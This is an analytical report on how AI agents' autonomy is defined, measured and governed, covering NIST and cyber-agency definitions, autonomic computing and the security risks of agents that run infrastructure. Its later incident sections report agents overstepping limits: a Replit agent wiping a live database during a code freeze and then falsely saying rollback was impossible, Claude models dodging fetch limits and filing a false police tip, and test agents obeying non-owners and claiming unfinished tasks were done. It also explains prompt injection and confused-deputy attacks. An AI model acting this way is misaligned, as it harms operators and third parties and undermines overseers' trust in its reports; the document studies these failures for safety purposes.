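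Feng and colleagues partly avoid the board's first complaint because they define their levels by what the user does, but the second complaint still applies. The server agent in the table's second row reads logs without asking but waits for permission to restart anything, so calling it a level 4 agent combines two quite different arrangements into one rating. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to place 30 commercial products on the ladder and found that most also operate across a range of levels. They put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, was at levels 1 to 3 while a user designed an agent and at level 5 once the agent ran on automatic triggers.

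### Measuring agents before release

One way to measure autonomy is to read the agent's code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that runs the loop, for how much impact it allows and how much oversight it requires. They tried this on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Inspecting the code avoids the expense and risk of running the agent. But when the code includes an approval step, it doesn't show whether the engineer reads each request or clicks "yes" without looking.

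Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the user and agent interact, and propose what they call an assisted evaluation instead. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the tester gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, and the agent's level depends on how much help it needed to succeed.

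This is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design decision, because an agent designed to run without supervision would get a low grade on this test if it kept failing without help. The test would help determine how much freedom an agent can handle, but it wouldn't measure how much freedom its developer has given it.

### Measuring agents in use

Anthropic, which sells AI agents, has published the largest measurements of agents at work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on individual tool calls made by its customers' agents.

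The researchers timed each Claude Code turn, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so the researchers suspect that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it.

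They also conclude that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of their evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. As the researchers acknowledge, that figure is how long a human would need, not how long the model runs, so the gap between five hours and 45 minutes shows little by itself. Run length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn and a user may watch every minute of a long one.

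Approval settings are closer to what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Only the most enthusiastic users reach 750 sessions, so some of this difference may reflect which users stay rather than how their behavior changes with experience.

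Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking each step in advance and experienced users watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption may not catch a mistake. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering.

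Anthropic also advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Its data show that experienced users prefer monitoring agents to approving each action, but they don't show whether monitoring catches as many errors.

The customer data are broader but shallower. Claude rated 998,481 tool calls for risk and for autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Two of the groups resemble the work of the server-maintenance agent. Routine checks of a system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while deploying fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. About 73% of all calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.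 The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The researchers could see only single calls, so they could not tell whether a series of harmless-looking calls was dangerous as a whole, whether a person reviewed the result later, or whether the calls were part of a test.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured who makes the decisions. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. In Castelfranchi's terms, these agents had much executive autonomy, while users still set most of the goals. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, with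 about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

This measure does not depend on the model's speed, and it separates two things that run length combines. But the study covered only interactive sessions. It left out runs that other software starts with no person present, which the researchers say make up a substantial share of use. Autonomy from the operator is presumably greatest in those runs.

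Staufer and colleagues studied many companies' products rather than one company's users. They recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025, and rated the agents' autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. Chat assistants that take turns with the user were mostly at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, were at levels 4 to 5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, continued without further approval after a user sent a request. Agents that businesses build on commercial platforms often ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, triggered by an incoming email or a database change.

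According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than just its underlying model. Four of the 30 products ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. If there really is no way to stop them, they give people less control than even level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scheme, where the observer always has an off-switch.

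Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so an undocumented off-switch would count as missing. For platforms on which customers build agents, they graded the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, which may be more autonomous than most agents in use. To be included, a product had to reach at least level 2, make three or more tool calls by itself and be able to change things on a computer, so the index cannot be used to estimate how common low-autonomy products are. The index also excluded specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. The server-maintenance agent and Google's AI Operator would not qualify, although both can alter live infrastructure.

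### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much a model controls the program around it, and argues against building systems at the top level. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between two branches of the program, then picks which function to run and with what inputs, and then decides whether the program continues to another step. At the top level, it writes and runs new code.

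Their argument starts from the premise that each step up this ladder transfers control from people to the system. This is true of control over the program's flow, but the ladder does not measure supervision. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top, yet by default it asks the user to approve each action. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". The premise is much easier to defend under that definition, but far fewer systems count as fully autonomous.

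Mitchell and colleagues then argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risk to them. They base this on descriptions of agents from product material, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, which they used to identify the values at stake and judge how increasing autonomy affects each. For accuracy, a false output from a language model can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, and such errors compound over many steps. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often it causes harm. For some values, such as assistance to users, they find that benefits grow along with the risks.

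Mitchell and colleagues need only claim that the *same* task becomes riskier as people give up control of it. Anthropic's tool-call scores don't refute this premise, because they compare different tasks. Unsupervised health checks scored much lower for risk than closely directed work with laboratory chemicals. The premise does have exceptions. Feng and colleagues point out that when information is too complex for the user to follow, the user's intervention can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Still, taking away a competent person's ability to intervene removes one chance to catch a mistake, so the premise is reasonable as a general rule.

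Mitchell and colleagues argue that a system at the highest level of autonomy, with complete freedom to create and execute code, might override human control altogether, and that the worst outcomes include loss of life. Feng and colleagues, however, think that careful development of a level 5 agent may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that such an agent is still subject to predefined constraints and so isn't fully autonomous in their sense. That answer protects their argument, but it also means the argument doesn't apply to a contained agent that nobody supervises, whose safety depends on how good the containment is.

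Finally, Mitchell and colleagues hold that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. But that control can be slight. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so once a user clicks "approve", and they judge the risks to be similar. If they are right, a ban on only fully autonomous agents would permit others that are nearly as dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the balance depends on how much autonomy remains, how complex the tasks are and what the human actually does. These conditions seem to matter more to their argument than the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems.

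*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defends what sounds like the same position but uses a different scale, taken from a 1990 paper by Bernard Zeigler. A system at level 1 achieves the objectives people set for it, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. The paper defines full autonomy as level 3 without responsible human oversight. The scale treats working alone, adapting and choosing goals as successive levels of autonomy, although a system can do one of these without the others.

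The two papers would therefore prohibit different systems. An agent that wrote and ran any code it chose in pursuit of a goal fixed by a person would be fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues but not for Adewumi and colleagues. The reverse would be true of an unsupervised system that invented its own goals but could use only a few preset functions.

Some researchers want full autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues mention Liu and colleagues, who argued for it in AI generally, and Riesen, who made a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen does not explain whose laws these would be or how anyone would verify that a weapon obeyed them. They add that a level 2 weapon, which adapts but cannot set its own goals, would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsible oversaw it, even though level 2 is not the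 top of their scale.

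## Definitions based on autonomous operation in software and infrastructure

For people who run computer networks, knowing which programs can change things on their machines without a person choosing each step is a more practical concern than full autonomy. Two official definitions from 2026 address this concern. They are *operation-centred*, meaning that they identify agentic AI by whether it acts on other systems without continuous human direction, and neither requires a system to learn.

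### NIST's definition

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes AI agent systems as capable of planning and of taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. Such a system consists of at least one generative AI model (one that produces new content, such as text or code) and scaffolding software that gives the model tools to take "a range of discretionary actions".

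NIST's definition requires a generative model, which excludes thermostats and backup scripts, and a scaffold, which excludes a model on its own. One model is enough, since NIST mentions systems with several sub-agents but doesn't limit the term to them. It uses "AI agents" and "agentic AI" to mean the same thing. NIST says agents "can be deployed with little to no human oversight" but doesn't make this a requirement. It doesn't define "planning" or "discretionary".

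NIST then limited its inquiry to agents that can affect *external state*, meaning they can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". External state includes files, accounts and running servers, but not the agent's own prompt. NIST also excluded chatbots and document-lookup systems that are not set up to act autonomously.

This limit is not entirely sharp. A server agent that can only read logs changes nothing in the ordinary sense, but each query may leave an entry in the database's access log. If the agent can also search the web, it might include a password in a search query, and a copy would then stay on a third party's server. An engineer would want to count the leaked password but not the log entry, although both are persistent changes outside the system.

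### The definition of six cyber agencies

In May 2026 six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They define agentic AI systems as containing one or more agents that rely on an AI model, such as a language model, to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. They then list what distinguishes these systems from earlier uses of language models:

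- Agentic systems accomplish *underspecified objectives*, so a user can ask for a result without spelling out everything that it involves.
- They act autonomously, and people intend them to operate "without continuous human intervention".
- Their behaviour is goal-directed. The agencies' example of a goal is "minimise downtime for this server".
- They create long-term plans.

The list resembles the four dimensions that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2023, which included underspecification, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Chan and colleagues used their dimensions to grade systems by degree, whereas the agencies use similar features to define a category without stating how much of each a system needs. The server agent that Lehrburger and He tested finished its repair in a handful of tool calls, which few people would call a long-term plan, but it is plainly the sort of system the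 agencies have in mind.

The backup script runs unattended with broad privileges and makes lasting changes to another machine, so on those points it is at least as good a candidate as the server agent. Even if NIST and the agencies dropped their requirement for a model, the script would still not qualify, because it doesn't plan and an administrator specified exactly which files it should copy. Operating unattended is therefore not enough under either definition, and the system also needs some latitude in how it does the job.

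The server agent with fixed weights meets every part of NIST's definition, and it falls within the inquiry because it can edit files and restart services. It also meets the agencies' definition if "long-term" is read loosely. The agencies count memory as a component of an agentic system but don't require it to persist between tasks. Giving the agent a permanent file of notes would therefore not change its status under either definition.

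### Agents and workflows

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) divides systems that have a model and tools into workflows and agents. In a *workflow*, developers connect models and tools "through predefined code paths", whereas in an *agent*, the model directs its own process and tool use.

A company could automate server maintenance with either a workflow or an agent. In a workflow, the code might always fetch the recent alerts and then the logs, ask a model to summarise both, and email the summary to an engineer. The model would write the summary but wouldn't choose the next step. In an agent, the model could look at the alerts and request a configuration file instead of the logs. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and workflows for well-defined tasks where consistency matters more.

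Definitions disagree about whether some designs count as agents. In *routing*, a model sorts an incoming message into a category, such as a refund request, and the code sends it to the matching process. Anthropic counts this as a workflow. But LangChain, which makes software for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application" (quoted in Bent). Routing meets that definition because the model's answer determines which part of the program runs.

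Anthropic's category of workflows also includes designs in which a central model breaks a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. The developer fixes this sequence, but the central model chooses the parts at run time. A coding product built this way can determine which files to change and what to change in each. A simple agent with two read-only tools would have less latitude, so the distinction between workflows and agents is at best a rough guide to how much a model controls.

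Anthropic uses "agentic systems" for both workflows and agents, so a product can be agentic in Anthropic's terms without being an agent, but not in NIST's terms.

### Autonomic computing

Engineers wanted software to manage other software long before language models could help. In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair. It proposed *autonomic computing*, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes computing systems that "can manage themselves given high-level objectives from administrators". These systems would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves.

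The basic unit pairs something that needs managing, such as a database or a printer, with an *autonomic manager* that runs a cycle of four steps:

1. *Monitor*: collect readings from the managed component and its surroundings.
2. *Analyse*: work out from the readings whether something is wrong, and why.
3. *Plan*: choose actions that serve the objectives.
4. *Execute*: carry out the actions, after which monitoring shows their effect.

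All four steps use the same store of knowledge. In an example from the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, a manager that detects a full disk notifies someone that the server needs a bigger drive and runs disk-cleaning utilities in the meantime. It does this because people wrote the response into its policies.

Kephart and Chess regarded these units as agents because the units had the recognised features of software agents, namely autonomy, proactivity and goal-directed interaction with an environment. They expected people to hand over control gradually. Systems would at first only collect information, then suggest actions, and later make low-level decisions as people came to trust them.

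### One fault, two controllers

The table compares what Lehrburger and He's language-model agent did about the faulty deployment in their simulation with what an autonomic manager of the kind Kephart and Chess describe would do.

| Step | Autonomic manager | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Continuously samples the measurements its designers chose | Starts when a user reports errors, then selects metrics, files and logs to query |
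| Analyse | Finds that tests fail after an upgrade and traces the fault through a map of dependencies | Connects the error rate with a deployment note written in English |
| Plan | Selects a stored response, such as restoring the old version | Proposes a repair, which the user then approves and spells out |
| Execute | Restores the old version and sends a ticket to a developer | Edits the file, restarts the service and checks the result |
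| Knowledge | Policies and fault models that people built for such systems | The model's weights, plus the instructions and results in the prompt |

The autonomic manager would probably have done better than the language-model agent. In Kephart and Chess's example, a system restores its old version as soon as tests find faulty output, minutes after a bad upgrade, without waiting for a complaint or permission. It therefore has more autonomy from its operator than the agent had, so this kind of independence did not originate with language models.

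Autonomic managers and language-model agents differ in how they handle a fault that nobody has prepared for. Suppose a service fails because a supplier has moved to a new web address, and the only sign of this is a sentence in an error message. An autonomic manager with no matching rule would alert a programmer, as Kephart and Chess intended. A language-model agent could read the sentence, find the setting that holds the old address and change it. But the same ability makes the agent vulnerable to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. A program that only counts errors is not vulnerable to instructions hidden in an error message, because it does not interpret the text.

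The contrast is not absolute. Lehrburger and He's standing instructions guided the agent's investigation, much as a policy would. Kephart and Chess hoped for managers that would experiment, learn and negotiate with one another, though they presented all this as a long-term research goal.

### Levels of autonomous networks

Telephone and internet companies use a similar control cycle. 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, describes a loop of monitoring, analytics, decision and execution. Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Networks*, a white paper for the industry association TM Forum, turned these functions into a scale from 0 to 5. Each level specifies whether people, systems or both perform each function:

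| Function | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | Systems | Systems | Systems | Systems |
| Awareness | People | People | Both | Systems | Systems | Systems |
| Analysis | People | People | People | Both | Systems | Systems |
| Decision | People | People | People | Both | Systems | Systems |
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Both | Systems |

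Levels 1 to 4 apply only in selected situations, while level 5 applies in all situations. The white paper also links the levels to repair times, which fall from weeks at level 0 to seconds at level 4. It describes services at level 5 as never failing, which is better read as an aspiration than a test a network could pass.

This scale lists functions separately, which partly addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint that a single level hides who does what. But on this scale, people hand over execution first and analysis later, and language-model agents often reverse that order. OpenAI's sample agent for incident response investigates an outage itself and leaves the repair to a person. No column in the table has systems doing the analysis while people carry out the work. Kephart and Chess's sequence, in which systems advise before they act, fits that agent better.

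In the last row, even intent passes to the system, but people would still choose the goals that a network at the top of the scale pursues without help. TM Forum uses "intents" for the objectives that govern a network, and in the white paper's account of level 5, the customer supplies them. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, a copy of part of a 3GPP specification, describes the system's role at level 4 as translating a stated intent into detailed instructions for the network and reporting whether the network has fulfilled it.

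Cisco's *Autonomous Networks for Service Providers* puts most operators at level 2 and calls AI agents or other machine learning crucial for moving beyond it. Cisco sells network equipment, so it has an interest in that advice, but the paper does show the two traditions merging. An operator could soon use an older rule-based controller and a language-model agent for the same job, and NIST's definition would cover only the agent.

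### What counts as discretion

NIST's definition depends heavily on the word "discretionary", and the obvious interpretations don't work. If the word means choosing between alternatives, a thermostat qualifies, since it switches the heating on or off.

Another possibility is unpredictability. *Agent Security RFI*, a reply to NIST from the think tank Center for a New American Security, contrasts traditional software, whose explicit logic gives predictable results, with agents, whose behaviour emerges from learned parameters. This difference is real, but unpredictability is not the same as discretion. A developer can make a language model's output nearly repeatable by always taking the most probable next word, without reducing the agent's discretion. A backup script that starts at a random hour is unpredictable but has no discretion.

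A more useful test is based on the code around the model. With the scaffold, the privileges and the state of the outside world held fixed, let *A*(*s*) be the set of actions that the scaffold would carry out in state *s* across all possible model outputs. If *A*(*s*) has several members, the model's output determines which one the scaffold carries out, but if it has only one, the model has no discretion.

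In routing, there are as many possible actions as the program has branches. Lehrburger and He's agent had many more, but the limits on its editing and command tools still restricted them. An unrestricted command line makes the possible actions practically endless.

An operator can apply this test by reading code and permissions, without understanding the model's weights. The test also counts freedom that nobody meant to give the agent. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic (2026) imagines an agent that has no access to email but passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Its developers might have thought it couldn't contact anyone, but the set of actions available to it already included sending text through the calendar.

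Discretion in this sense comes in degrees, and "a range" doesn't specify how much is enough. Actions are also hard to count, because two emails with different wording could be one action or two. Even a clear count wouldn't reflect what the actions can change. For example, a set of fifty harmless queries is larger than a set containing only "restart" and "delete". A rule would need a threshold, preferably one based on both the number of actions and what they can change.

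### Whether to require a generative model

NIST has practical reasons for requiring a generative model. It wanted to hear about risks specific to machine learning rather than faults that agents share with all software, such as weak authentication. In announcing the request, NIST said that these risks arise when a model's outputs are combined with the functions of software. The requirement is also easy to apply, because companies generally know whether their products use a language model.

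Most respondents accepted that agents are a distinct problem. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 substantive replies and found that they treated agents as different in kind from both traditional software and chatbots, usually because agents combine non-deterministic reasoning, delegated authority, persistent memory and many autonomous steps at machine speed. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, likewise report wide agreement that agents bring new threats, although respondents thought established security principles would still apply with some adaptation. Many respondents sell agents or products to secure them, and those who sell agent security have little commercial reason to dispute that agents are a new problem.

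Even so, the word "generative" is narrower than NIST's reasons for using it. NIST's list of risks includes corrupted training data, hidden backdoors in models and *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way nobody wanted. All of these can affect models that generate no text or images. A controller that learned by trial and error to cool a data centre could have plenty of discretion and a large effect on external state, but it would fall outside the definition. Bent similarly objects that research definitions built around language models overlook many other kinds of agent.

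The six agencies require only "an AI model, such as an LLM", so their definition could include the cooling controller. It might even include an autonomic manager from 2003, since Kephart and Chess suggested diagnosing faults with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which causes produce which symptoms. The broader wording therefore raises a new question about what counts as an AI model. This matters little in practice for the agencies, whose guidance deals mainly with language models. In a binding rule, "machine-learning model" would match NIST's concerns better than "generative model", but many more systems would then have to be checked against the other clauses.

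### Agents that need approval for every action

The server agent would still be an agent under NIST's definition if an engineer had to approve every command it proposed. The definition concerns what a system is *capable* of, and NIST lists approvals for consequential actions among the controls that might make agents safer. The system would also meet Anthropic's 2024 definition, because the model still directs the investigation and Anthropic expects agents to pause for human feedback.

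The agencies' definition, which uses the phrase "without continuous human intervention", is less clear. Approving every command looks like continuous intervention, so an agent that people intend to use only in this way would seem not to qualify. Elsewhere in the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners contrast generative AI with agents that act "without requiring human intervention". Taken literally, that phrase would exclude an agent with even one compulsory approval. The first phrase is better, because the agencies advise organisations to require approval for high-impact actions, and an agent used that way would not qualify under the second.

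In its reply to NIST, Anthropic described agents as systems that determine what actions to take "and then take them". It argued that users who had to approve every action could just as easily do the work themselves. This argument seems too strong for server maintenance, where an engineer can check a proposed one-line edit in seconds, even if finding the faulty line by hand would have taken an hour. It better fits sessions with hundreds of actions, where, as Anthropic also noted, people fall into the habit of clicking through approval requests.

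This habit is a good reason not to let approvals determine what counts as an agent. If they did, a company could exempt its product from a rule on agents by adding an approval button, whether or not anyone read the requests. A user of a product such as Claude Code could also turn a non-agent into an agent by switching on automatic approval. It makes more sense to classify a system by what it could do without approvals, and to treat approvals as a safeguard whose quality someone has to check.

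### Which autonomy these definitions need

The definitions from NIST and the six agencies presuppose autonomy from the operator, though NIST's requires only the capacity for it. They also require that the system have some freedom in how it carries out a task, which Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy. The backup script is autonomous from its operator but lacks this freedom.

Neither definition requires an agent to have more autonomy from its designer than the model acquires in training. An agent with fixed weights and no memory of previous jobs can qualify under either.

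Neither definition requires an agent to set its own goals. The agencies say an agent identifies goals "from user directions", and Anthropic describes agents as acting on behalf of a user. If an objective is underspecified, however, the agent has to work out what the user wants and may get this wrong. The agencies give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and might disable security updates to avoid restarting it.

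Anthropic told NIST that harm from a system working as built and within its permissions barely existed as a category for traditional software, because such software "does not pursue objectives". Autonomic computing is at least a partial exception. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human error but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in specifying goals.

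## Safety and accountability when agents operate infrastructure

An operation-centred definition covers systems that can make lasting changes to files, accounts and servers without a person directing each step. Anyone responsible for the safety of such a system will want to know which changes its privileges allow, on whose behalf it acts, whether its changes are reversible, and who is accountable for those that aren't. These questions are largely the same whether or not the system learns. A security team can find much of the information in configuration files and logs.

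In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet the agencies begin by observing that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence, so some organisations have already gone well beyond this advice.

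### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

- *Privilege*: An agent has more access than its job needs, so any error or attack does more damage. The scenario concerns a procurement agent that can approve payments.
- *Design and configuration*: Developers set the agent up insecurely. A customer-support agent gets its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.
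- *Behaviour*: An agent acts in a way that is unexpected, harmful or easy to exploit. Someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the request came from outside the IT group.
- *Structure*: Faults spread between connected agents and tools. Planning, retrieval and execution agents keep handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources, and then treat one another's invented results as true.
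- *Accountability*: Nobody can work out afterwards what caused an outcome. Several agents jointly approve a payment in error, and the logs are too fragmented to show which of them went wrong.

The categories overlap, and the agencies chose an odd scenario to illustrate behaviour risk. The update agent did what it was asked to do. The failure was in its permissions, which let it delete firewall logs for a person who had no right to delete them. The guidance has a better example in the agent that disables security updates to keep a server running, because nobody asks that agent to take the harmful step. The two cases need different remedies. A file-system rule would have protected the firewall logs whatever the prompt was, but a rule against postponing updates would also block the second agent when postponing them was sensible.

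Ordinary software shares the first two kinds of risk. A backup script that needs only one folder has too much privilege if it can read every file on the machine. But the script takes no requests, so nobody can misuse it by wording one cleverly.

### The confused deputy

In security, a *confused deputy* is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights uses to do what they could not do directly. The agencies' procurement scenario shows how an agent can become one:

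1. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and stop questioning them.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, one that nobody considered a serious risk.
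4. Through that tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully written requests. The agent carries them out with its own privileges, changing contracts and approving payments.
5. The logs record these actions under the agent's trusted identity. They look legitimate, so the organisation is slow to notice.

The finance system in this story enforces its rules correctly. It confirms that the procurement agent may approve payments, but it doesn't check who asked. The danger is that requesters can use the agent to take actions that its privileges allow but their own do not. An obvious fix is to limit the agent to actions that both its privileges and the requester's allow.

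Restricting an agent to its user's permissions goes too far, because the agent may need permissions of its own. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave the confused deputy problem its name, describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write to its own folder so that it could record usage statistics. The folder also held a billing file. When a user asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, it overwrote the bills. Restricting the compiler to the user's permissions would have saved the billing file but stopped the compiler from recording statistics. The compiler needed its own permission to record statistics and the user's to save the output. Hardy's solution was for users to hand over a permission together with the file name, so that the compiler could not apply the wrong one.

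This is harder to arrange for a language-model agent. Hardy's compiler received the user's file name as a separate input, whereas an agent's prompt can contain its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and a tool's output, all as text. The agencies warn that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and recommend a clear order of priority among instructions. But this works only if the model follows that order, and no ordinary code enforces it.

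The agencies' statement that the attacker "inherits" the agent's privileges could also describe an attacker who steals the agent's credentials and bypasses the model. That would not be a confused-deputy attack, because the agent would not have been tricked. Credentials that expire quickly help against theft but do nothing against a well-worded request to an agent that is working normally.

### What the agent chose and what its permissions allowed

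Real incidents usually involve both a bad choice by an agent and a permission that let the choice take effect. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent, which builds software from users' descriptions. By Lemkin's account, posted online at the time, the agent was under a code freeze and had been told to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

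The agent chose the command despite an explicit instruction. But the freeze existed only as text in the prompt, and the agent's permissions still let it change live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change addressed the agent's permissions, so it would protect customers even if the agent ignored its instructions again.

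The parties to another incident disagree about which part of it matters. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage that the Financial Times later linked to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to that account, engineers had set Kiro to make certain changes, and it determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee from the same report, who said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

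Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The outage affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* also cites a company spokesperson as saying that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action.

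The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because an agent can have too broad a role and also make a poor choice. Amazon's statement discusses the role at length but does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The company argues that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual action. This is true of the permissions, since a careless engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but less true of the choice, since a backup script with that role would have kept copying files. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible on either account.

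Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that are harder to blame on the agents' permissions. It groups the Claude models' actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shortening services to get past limits in a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

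One of the web forms that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted was a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

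The model had no special privileges on the police website and needed none, because anyone can fill in a public form. Operators can restrict quite precisely what an agent does to their own servers, but for other people's websites they can often only switch access on or off or block whole types of request. There was a related gap in Anthropic's fetch tool, which was meant to reach only certain addresses but also reached others when the model supplied a shortened link.

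In most of these cases, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), the model could not finish a task as given and worked around the limit instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The company thinks clearer statements of the target and the permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that screen the model's actions.

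### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) includes failed attempts to break AI agents, which incident reports leave out, and a full description of the set-up, which such reports seldom provide. The study ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, and access to email and the chat service Discord. The agents had an unrestricted command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit their own operating instructions. Each had an *owner*, who controlled its set-up. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents as owners or as *non-owners*, people without authority over them, and many tried to break the agents.

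Shapira and colleagues describe eleven failures. Agents followed instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up resources in endless loops. Impostors could pose as owners, and agents passed unsafe practices on to one another. In one case, an agent that was supposed to delete a confidential email had no tool for doing so. It disabled its whole email client instead, without properly checking that the information was gone. In other cases, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the machine showed that they had not.

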